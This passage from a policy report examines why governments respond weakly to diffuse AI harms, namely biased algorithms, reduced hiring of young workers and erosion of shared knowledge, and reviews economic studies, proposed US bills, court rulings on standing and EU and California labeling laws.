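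The harm from biased algorithms is therefore only partly concentrated. Losing a job or a home is serious, and the victims share a characteristic that advocates can organize around. But when a biased program causes someone to be rejected, the harm is almost as hard to see and to trace to its cause as it is for the graduate who can't find a job because of AI.

Opponents also cast regulation of biased algorithms as ideological. In his December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump singled out Colorado's law, claiming that it might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wanted federal policy to distinguish child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates." Companies that build or use these systems also had reason to object, because the law would have cost them money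 and exposed them to enforcement.

Victims still have some protection despite the retreat from these laws, because an employer that discriminates using software can still violate ordinary civil rights law. But people have to suspect discrimination before they sue, and a law on algorithms would be meant partly to reveal it.

### Rival explanations

Any explanation for the retreat on biased algorithms must also fit the other three cases. The table compares the four harms on the most likely explanations, using this report's rough judgments.

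| | Intimate deepfakes | Companion chatbots | Data centers | Biased algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-known victims are children** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Remedy is cheap for companies** | Yes | Fairly | No | No |
| **Existing kind of law to extend** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Towns have strong powers to act** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Both parties support action** | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
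| **Victims or families can tell they were harmed** | Yes | Usually | Yes | Rarely |
| **Named in the executive order's exemptions** | Child safety only | Child safety only | Yes | No |

Sympathy for children clearly mattered for deepfakes and chatbots. MultiState also mentions news stories about adults who killed themselves after relationships with chatbots, but the strictest provisions of Adam's Law protect minors. That may not be entirely due to sympathy, since adults have a stronger claim to privacy and companies wouldn't be expected to contact their parents. Sympathy for children can't explain the votes on data centers, and it doesn't fully explain the laws on intimate images. States had been passing laws on real images for over a decade before Berry's case, and those laws protected adults too.

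Named victims may have helped by campaigning for the bill, an effect the donation experiments didn't test. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democratic sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Cruz credited "relentless advocacy" by Berry, Mani and two others with making the act possible. Sponsors have reason to praise victims, so this is weak evidence about what changed votes. But Berry's mother did bring the problem to Cruz's office, and the families kept working on it for a year and a half, which people can't do if they don't know that an algorithm rejected them unfairly.

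The burden a remedy places on companies affects who fights it, as two responses to deepfakes illustrate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to delete particular images, and large platforms supported it. Minnesota's legislature banned the "nudification" technology that makes such images, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick, who wrote about the case for Techdirt, considers such apps harmful but thinks the ban is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. As in Colorado, the burden did not prevent enactment, but it gave a powerful opponent reason to attack the law afterward.

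People will sometimes support an expensive remedy, as some have with data center bans. A ban can stop a developer's project, and the town gives up tax revenue. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft was due to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people. That is about $700 per resident, more than many households would lose through higher electricity bills. Voters who turn down that much money either value peace and quiet highly or don't believe the promises. Gradient Flow thinks distrust is the main reason.

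Legislators could model several of these measures on existing laws. The highest courts of six states had already upheld laws against publishing real intimate images, which made a federal version less risky to write. Towns have regulated land use for about a century. But legislators writing rules for algorithms also had decades of civil rights law as a model, so the lack of one can't explain why those rules failed.

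Local control is a much better explanation for the speed of the response to data centers. A town that dislikes a project can refuse to rezone the land without the consent of people elsewhere who would benefit from more computing power. Monterey Park, a California city of 60,000, put a permanent ban on its ballot in June 2026, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). The clearest comparison is in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide pause but three local votes in November approved six-month pauses. Factory workers displaced during the China shock had no such option, because a city like Hickory, North Carolina, could not impose its own tariff.

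But a town's control over land has limits. A developer can build in another county or state, and a ban on construction does nothing for people harmed by the AI systems that run in data centers.

The December 2025 executive order is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Its exemptions for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI apply only to a proposal that White House advisers were to write for Congress. The sections on the litigation task force and on withholding broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws contain no exemption, so the order does not spare these laws from federal challenge, contrary to some descriptions. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress protect states' "generally applicable laws protecting children," which might not include a law written specifically for chatbots.

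The timing doesn't fit well either. Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and California and New York had enacted their first chatbot laws, before the order. Brennen notes that Colorado's law had already been in dispute for years. The threat to broadband money left no clear pattern. States without new AI laws by July 2026 had an average of $921 million at stake, compared with $742 million for states with them, as one would expect if the threat had worked. But Brennen calculated that adding California to the states with AI laws would reverse the comparison, and California enacted several in September.

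Even so, the order probably made things harder for supporters of broad discrimination laws, who were already in a difficult position. A state that revived such a law would risk a federal lawsuit, and could expect little pressure to act from victims who don't know they were harmed.

That leaves visibility and partisan conflict, which are harder to separate. Laws restricting health insurers' use of AI help a little, because Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington both passed them in 2026, which suggests that legislators in both parties are willing to regulate automated decisions about individuals. But patients know when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, and rules for insurers don't raise the same arguments about race and ideology, so either explanation could account for these laws. A better test would be a form of algorithmic bias whose victims do find out, such as wrongful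 arrests caused by faulty face matching. If legislators in both parties acted on those cases but not on biased hiring programs, visibility would be the more likely explanation.

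## Job losses from AI

Job losses from AI are easier to see when employers lay people off than when they stop hiring. The losses can cluster in a few towns, as job losses did in the China shock, or spread across the country. Early evidence suggests that AI's effects will be geographically widespread, but that young people in certain occupations may already be getting fewer jobs.

### How evenly the losses may spread

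*AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compares the exposure of commuting zones to Chinese imports and to AI. The ten zones most exposed to imports had about 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, while the ten most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average.

EIG adapted the method of Autor and colleagues to measure workers' exposure to the China shock. It calculated how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output, and assigned that figure to the industry's workers. About 82% of American workers had no exposure. For the most exposed 5%, about 6 million people, imports grew by at least 15 percentage points of output. In footwear, they grew by 77 points.

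AI has no equivalent of import data, so EIG used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Human experts and an early version of the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. Less than 1% of workers are in occupations with 90% exposure, but about 27% are in occupations with at least 50% exposure.

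Suppose that imports and AI each eliminate 1% of the jobs in the average zone, and that losses are proportional to exposure. The ten hardest-hit zones would then lose 5.8% of their jobs to imports but only 1.2% to AI. AI would have to eliminate about 4.8% of jobs in the average zone to match the losses from imports in the hardest-hit zones.

But exposed jobs will not necessarily be lost. An employer whose staff can do a task in half the time may need fewer people, or it may cut its prices and attract so many customers that it needs more. EIG notes that nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must be able to do before the job is at risk. Employers may also adopt AI sooner in some cities than in others, so cities with similar exposure could have very different job losses.

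The two ratios differ partly because of how EIG measures exposure. Most workers had no exposure to Chinese imports, so the average was low and a few factory towns could have many times the average. Almost every place has some office work, so average exposure to AI is higher. If AI could do a third of the tasks in the average zone, even a zone where it could do every task would have only three times the average exposure.

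EIG argues that workers adjust more easily when job losses are dispersed. Americans lose roughly 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and business closures, and most local economies absorb the losses because other employers are hiring. When a large share of a town's jobs disappears at once, workers have few other employers to turn to, and shops lose customers too. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates to fight a national slump, but it can't cut them for a single town such as Hickory, North Carolina.

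The workers most exposed to AI also have more education and higher pay than those most exposed to imports. EIG cites research on the China shock that found low-wage manufacturing workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of initial earnings over 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing.

If EIG is right, spreading job losses thinly reduces the harm as well as the pressure on politicians, so governments could respond less to scattered losses without giving them too little weight. But the well-paid workers who coped with the China shock had experience to offer another employer, which new graduates lack despite their education. EIG also acknowledges that AI could displace more people than imports did, and do so faster, but considers this unlikely, partly because companies need time to build enough data centers.

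### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI's effects may be spread evenly across regions but unevenly across age groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, employment of people the same age grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

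Total employment figures obscure most of the decline in occupations more exposed to AI. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by just 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that decline. Employment at all ages rose by about 6%.

The gap exists because employers have cut back more on hiring young people for exposed occupations than for others. Since 2022, young workers' chances of leaving or losing their jobs have fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones.

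Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these patterns, but several facts point to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. It also persists when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded.

There are other reasons to be cautious about attributing the gap to AI. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Young workers' employment growth differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for the share of workers with college degrees has the largest effect, halving the difference to nine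 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to eight, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect graduates more because language models are good at using the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach.

France has a similar pattern. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* describes a study by the Banque de France (the central bank) and the business school HEC Paris, which found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But the Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that total employment at companies using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that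 at other companies.

Headcount can hold steady because fewer people are leaving. In the most exposed occupations, the number of young people whose permanent contracts ended fell by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed. Fewer departures could also explain the drop in hiring, since a company that normally replaces 20 departing workers a year will hire only 15 if only 15 leave, whether or not it uses AI. But workers may be staying because they have heard that jobs are scarce, in which case AI could still be the original cause.

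The Canadian evidence is less consistent. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and that almost 90% of companies that adopted AI said their employment levels had not changed. Statistics Canada later found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

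Researchers at the Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. They estimated that the gap between the most and least exposed workers in the likelihood of finding a job widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. Both Canadian institutions could be right, because one measured employment and hiring while the other measured how readily workers found jobs. If more people are competing for each opening in exposed occupations, their chances of finding a job can fall even when hiring declines equally everywhere.

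The studies disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring, but none finds a wave of layoffs. Any harm AI is doing to employment is therefore unusually hard to see.

### Why missing vacancies have no claimant

A company with 1,000 employees might normally hire 150 people a year to replace the 150 who leave. If it hires only 100 in the year after it adopts AI, it will end that year with 950 employees without having dismissed anyone.

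If a company hired 100 people instead of 150 because of AI, and 3,000 people applied, each applicant's chance of getting a job fell from 5% to 3.3%. Fifty people missed out on a job because of AI, but nobody can say which 50. Their severe loss looks to applicants like a slightly lower chance for everyone, and 2,850 of the 3,000 would have been rejected anyway.

Layoffs trigger several procedures. US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The workers can file for unemployment benefits, which adds to a weekly government count, and a union can file a grievance. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), three workers could have petitioned for aid on behalf of the whole workplace. All these procedures depend on workers losing jobs, so none of them begins when a company leaves 50 vacancies unfilled.

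The victims also do not share a representative. If the 75,000 missing hires in France each year were spread evenly over the National Assembly's 577 constituencies, each constituency would have about 130. The closure of a factory with 130 workers would be local news, but the young people who miss out on these jobs may never meet.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the main US government surveys either do not record the necessary details or are too small to reliably track young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The best American evidence therefore comes from a private company's payroll records.

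### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want better data on how AI affects jobs. In December 2025, four months after Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results, Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act with support from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, create a research hub in the Labor Department and track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

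That disclosure would cover the more visible part of the harm. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that data on young workers in exposed fields were "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs." She recommended adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file, so that officials could see which jobs are growing or shrinking without relying on employers to admit that they had replaced workers with AI.

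Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies to report how many positions they decided not to fill because of AI, as well as how many people they laid off. These reports would be useful but could easily be inaccurate. A manager may have several reasons for not replacing a departing clerk, and has little incentive to report AI as one of them because that would attract attention.

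Other bills would provide money. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create an AI Horizon Fund paid for by the industry. The fund would support training, apprenticeships, unemployment benefits and national service jobs, according to statements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, says the service jobs could give work experience to entry-level workers "being squeezed out by AI". The bill's supporters include the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, so displaced workers have organized allies.

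Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. People displaced by technology could get more support while they retrain. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers. Wyden also proposed taxing data centers to raise money for worker assistance.

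Anthropic has proposed a program called Automation Adjustment Assistance, a name that recalls TAA. If the program required workers to show that they lost their jobs to automation, it would probably have the same problems with proof as TAA.

| Proposal | Main measures | Could it help someone never hired? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Workforce PREPARE Act** | Better surveys, research and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Only by improving the data |
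| **AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act** | Company reports on AI layoffs and unfilled positions | Only by improving the data |
| **Make AI Work for Americans Act** | Industry-funded training, apprenticeships and service jobs | Yes |
| **Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act** | Longer and broader unemployment benefits, aid during retraining | Perhaps, through the jobseeker's allowance |
| **Automation Adjustment Assistance** | Aid for workers displaced by automation | Probably not |

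CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described a series of recent efforts to protect workers. All of the bills were still proposals when it was published in late October 2026. New York has one of the few measures in effect. Since March 2025, its labor department has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether AI or other automation contributed. Like the PREPARE Act's disclosure rule, the question does not cover vacancies.

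Senators from both parties have sponsored the bills that would collect information, but only Democrats have sponsored Wyden's. That is unsurprising, since new benefits cost money and a tax on data centers would face organized opposition. Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Senate. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could veto the bill.

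It is too early to call Congress slow to respond to job losses from AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law just under 20 months after Elliston Berry discovered the fake images of herself, and Congress would have until April 2027 to respond as quickly to the first Stanford results. But Congress could address Berry's case with a single law against an act that almost nobody defends, while helping young people who can't find work would probably take several programs and regular funding.

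Wyden's bill also shows how a response can depend on a harm becoming visible. A sharp rise in unemployment might provoke a backlash, but a shortage of entry-level jobs could do a lot of damage without causing one. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of the workforce and AI leaves a fifth of them without work. National unemployment would rise by two percentage points, perhaps from 5% to 7%, and the bill's extension to 52 weeks would not begin.

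### Unions and licenses

Some workers have obtained protection from AI through union contracts, without new federal law. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118, partly because of AI. The writers' 2023 contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using its output to reduce a writer's credit. Studios also had to tell writers when material they provided came from AI. The actors' contract required studios to get an actor's consent before using a digital replica of the actor, and to pay for its use.

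Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their union then won a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment and protects jobs when ports introduce partly automated machines. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the dockworkers during the negotiations.

These contracts are private agreements, not political responses in themselves, and each union had unusual advantages. Dockworkers can stop a large part of the country's trade within hours. Actors are famous, and when a studio copies an actor's face, the victim is obvious. The contracts therefore can't show how much organization alone would achieve for other workers, such as those in customer service.

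Unions mainly protect people who already have jobs, as Olson's reasoning about closed professions would suggest. But some contract terms also help people who have not been hired yet. The writers' contract set a minimum number of writers for many television series, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. If a studio employs four writers when the contract requires six, it has violated the contract, and the union can file a grievance over the two missing jobs without knowing who would have filled them. Such a rule also raises costs, and it may preserve jobs that AI has made unnecessary. In any case, only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

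Licensing laws can be another way to reserve work for humans. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative tasks. Nevada adopted similar restrictions the same year. The laws' stated purpose is to protect patients, the kind of public-interest justification that Trumbull considers important. They also protect therapists' incomes, and future therapists may benefit as much as current ones because the restrictions apply to the work rather than to particular jobs.

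Software developers and customer service workers, two of the groups that Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine most closely, have no comparable licenses. Legislators would find it harder to argue that a chatbot endangers the public by answering a question about a late parcel. The difference between therapists and customer service workers may therefore reflect the risk to clients as well as the strength of professional organizations.

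### Acting on mixed evidence

A weak government response to job losses from AI could be reasonable, because those losses may not be happening. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concluded in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because companies' use of AI was still modest. It also noted that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. If hiring is weak because of interest rates or trade disputes, it may recover on its own, and retraining people for other occupations could waste their time and public money.

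But some of the uncertainty about job losses comes from the harm itself, because researchers can only estimate how many people companies would have hired without AI. A diffuse harm will often have weaker evidence behind it than a concentrated harm of the same size. Weak evidence and diffuseness are therefore not entirely separate explanations for a weak political response, because diffuseness can weaken the evidence.

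Even if job losses are uncertain, the expected harm is not zero. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that 400,000 young people will lose a job to AI each year, and a three-in-four chance that none will. The expected loss is 100,000 jobs a year, but a government that does nothing until it is sure acts as if it were zero.

Governments should require more evidence for policies that would be more expensive to get wrong. A large retraining program would be an expensive mistake if AI turned out not to be the problem. Unemployment benefits that last longer only when unemployment is high cost little if it stays low, so legislators can agree to them without settling the dispute about AI. Better statistics cost even less and are useful whatever effect AI has on jobs.

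The objection is therefore a much better reason to delay retraining than to delay data collection. Almost nobody at the July hearing expected mass unemployment, but the witnesses still asked for better data. Collecting it is cheap and has support from both parties, so if Congress continues not to act, that will be better evidence of neglect than the absence of a large aid program. It will not be conclusive, since most bills on any subject die for lack of time or attention. The new data might also show that AI has had little effect on hiring, in which case Congress will have lost nothing by waiting to spend more.

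## Damage from AI to shared knowledge

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs and to know which sources to trust. It may have no individual victim. If the forums, reference works and news reports that people rely on get slightly worse every year, everybody loses a little, and nobody can say exactly when it happened. By contrast, when AI leads a company to leave a vacancy unfilled, somebody misses out on a job, even if nobody can say who. Hung and colleagues found that few federal AI documents mention the loss of shared facts.

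### How a knowledge commons erodes

Suppose a programmer runs into an unfamiliar error. Asking about it on a public forum takes an hour, but the answer will later save 100 other programmers ten minutes each. A chatbot solves the problem in five minutes, but the answer stays in a private chat. The programmer saves 55 minutes, while the other 100 lose almost 17 hours in total.

That loss isn't certain, because the others may have chatbots too, and nobody needs the forum post if a chatbot can already give the answer. Errors in new software are a problem, though, because chatbots get much of their information from posts like the one the programmer didn't write.

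Economists call a resource that everyone can use a commons. The usual example is a pasture that villagers ruin by grazing too many animals on it. A knowledge commons, such as an encyclopedia, doesn't wear out from being read, but it can deteriorate if people stop adding to it or fill it with junk. A seller who posts 1,000 AI-written reviews gains some customers and leaves every shopper with less reason to trust reviews. As in Olson's theory, everyone benefits when a seller holds back, but only that seller gives up the extra customers.

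Trust can fall even among people who have never seen a fake. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes a "liar's dividend", in which people who believe that misinformation is everywhere can more easily dismiss authentic material as fake. For example, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. Public warnings about deepfakes may therefore make authentic material easier to dismiss.

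### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) worked out when the convenience of AI for individuals could destroy shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that is useful to everybody, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge that is useful for one decision, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study a problem learn some of both, but their personal reward comes from the specific knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, they study less and so add less to general knowledge.

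For example, suppose doctors get the general part of a decision right 80% of the time and the specific part 60% of the time, and a treatment works only if both are right. If the two are independent, 48% of treatments work. AI advice that raises accuracy on the specific part to 90% increases the success rate to 72%. But if doctors then learn so much less that they get the general part right only half the time, the success rate falls to 45%, which is lower than before AI.

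The model measures general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. In each period people contribute an amount *C*, which depends on how hard they study and how widely they share what they learn. Meanwhile the world changes, which makes old knowledge less accurate and adds an amount *D* to the variance. The next period's precision is given by

1 / *X*(next) = 1 / (*X* + *C*) + *D*.

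If *X* is 10 and *D* is 0.05, a contribution of 10 keeps the stock of knowledge constant. If AI reduces the contribution to 5, the stock falls to about 8.6 in the next period and would eventually settle at 7.8. But it may fall further, because specific knowledge is worth less to people who understand less in general, so they study even less.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when their personal reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to half its earlier level, which is more than enough to maintain the remaining knowledge, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which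 is too little, and the stock shrinks toward zero.

Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Above 4, a community that starts with enough knowledge can keep most of it as long as the accuracy of AI advice stays below a certain level. Beyond that level, shared knowledge always collapses in the long run. In both cases, improving AI eventually makes people worse off in the model, while better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

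*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports a similar result from a model by Baumann and others. They assume that a generative AI model becomes less useful as more people use it, and find that people can end up worse off than before AI existed.

### What critics dispute

The most important criticism of the basic model, raised in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), is that it assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. But AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists a large body of new knowledge that anyone can use. In the example above, an AI contribution of 5 would fully replace what people no longer contribute. AI can also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

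Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In one extension of their model, AI makes its own discoveries, and knowledge never falls to zero. More accurate personal advice from AI still reduces the stock of knowledge, but this result assumes that AI's discoveries stay constant as its advice improves. In practice both have improved together, so the stock could rise or fall.

AI's effect on shared knowledge probably differs by subject. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI can create new knowledge most easily where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof. It can't report what happened at a town council meeting unless somebody went. Their model may therefore describe local news better than mathematics.

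Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort either. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licenses and reputations depend on their own knowledge, and higher where nobody checks how much people know. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model leaves out experienced people whose main work is producing and preserving knowledge for others. Even a few of them would prevent complete collapse. But many of them need an income, and a newspaper that loses its readers to chatbots will employ fewer reporters.

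The proposed remedy would be hard to enact even if the model were right. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes it as a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi note that no company wants to make its own product worse. Users would also object, as motorists did to the ignition interlock, because they would notice the worse advice every day but could not see the knowledge the cap was protecting.

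### What researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest on whether AI draws people away from public sources. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others found that questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar platforms and with places where ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and others, which found that people also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects for which ChatGPT was a good substitute.

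Human visits to Wikipedia have also declined. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that they had fallen about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI answers in search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't. Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

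None of this proves that people know less. Kallel and El Louadi warn that programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count the answers. The public would still lose access to those answers. But AI companies may be able to learn from the chats and pass the answers on to other users, so the knowledge would survive but belong to a company.

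Errors in AI answers are also well documented. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The study tested free versions from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, and they did not apply the same test to their own reporting.

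The response to an AI error depends partly on who can discover it. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, mentions a British barrister who gave the High Court citations to cases that didn't exist, apparently because AI had invented them. The judges could look up the cases, and they knew who had submitted the citations. But someone who gets a wrong answer from AI about a foreign election will probably never find out it was wrong.

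The largest experiment on AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models changed people's opinions, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the researchers paid participants, and voters may not choose to spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

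The evidence that AI makes people's views more uniform is weaker. In a small laboratory study by Kosmyna and others, people who used ChatGPT wrote more similar essays than people who wrote unaided. Kommerskollegium thinks that chatbots may give everyone the same answers and present disputed claims as settled, whereas social media feeds can divide people by showing them different things. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how much feeds divide people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, shows that replacing several specialized AI systems with one global system makes people learn less accurately about at least one subject.

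Researchers have established that AI is reducing activity on some public sites, makes errors about the news and can change people's opinions in experiments. It is still a conjecture that these effects add up to a public that knows less, thinks more alike or trusts the wrong sources. A government weighing this harm against others would have no reliable figure for it.

### Injury without a plaintiff

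American law offers little remedy for a loss this vague. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a credit reporting agency had wrongly labeled 8,185 people as potential terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to third parties, according to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court, as SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* reports. The other 6,332 could not, even though their files contained the same kind of false label.

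A person who sues must also show that the defendant caused the injury and that a court can remedy it. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* explains that the injury must be "real" and not "abstract". A reader who is slightly worse informed because thousands of websites publish careless AI text would meet none of these requirements. They can't show what they would otherwise have believed, which website misled them or what a judge could order to put it right.

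Most claims about damage to shared knowledge fail because the injury is hard to describe and its cause is hard to trace. Having many victims does not by itself defeat a claim. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over campaign information they had not received, even though no other voter had received it either. Those voters, however, could name the information and the law that entitled them to it.

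These limits apply to private lawsuits in federal court. State courts can set their own rules, and a government agency can enforce a law without having been harmed itself. But an agency still needs a law to enforce, and writing one is difficult. LawAI notes that it is extremely hard to define "false" or "misleading" in a consistent and apolitical way. The First Amendment also protects many false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, a lie much easier to disprove than most false claims about politics or health.

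European regulators have fewer of these problems, because they can act without a plaintiff and can restrict more kinds of speech. Yet Kommerskollegium sees a gap in EU law too, giving the example of an AI system that makes a million lawful recommendations, each harmless alone, that all push people toward the same behavior and might together cause harm. One authority supervises products and another supervises platforms, but none is responsible for the combined effect on society. The US and the EU share this gap, which suggests that American rules on lawsuits and speech are only part of the explanation.

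### Labels and risk assessments

Governments have not ignored the problem entirely. Three laws bear directly on it.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | EU Digital Services Act | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Companies that make or use AI systems | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly EU users | Developers of widely used generative AI |
| **Main duty** | Identify chatbots, deepfakes and some AI-written text | Assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public debate and elections | Mark AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool |
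| **Timing** | From August 2, 2026 | From 2023 for the largest platforms | Start moved from January to August 2, 2026 |
| **Important gap** | How widely misleading content spreads | No clear point at which gradual, lawful harm requires action | Text |

The EU's labeling rules are the newest. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) gives August 2 as their starting date, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026) describes their aim as letting Europeans know immediately whether online content is real or fake. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* instead gives December 2 as the starting date for the marking duties. The two dates probably refer to different parts of the rules, which cover both visible labels and marks that only software can read.

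A label shows who or what made something, not whether it is true. An accurate AI summary of a court ruling may need a label, while a false rumor typed by a person does not. Labels are most useful against impersonation, such as a fake video of a mayor. They do little about factual errors in a chatbot's answer, since the user already knows that the answer came from AI. The EU exempts AI-written text from labeling if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. This rule is sensible for newspapers, but a careless publisher could give an article only a cursory review.

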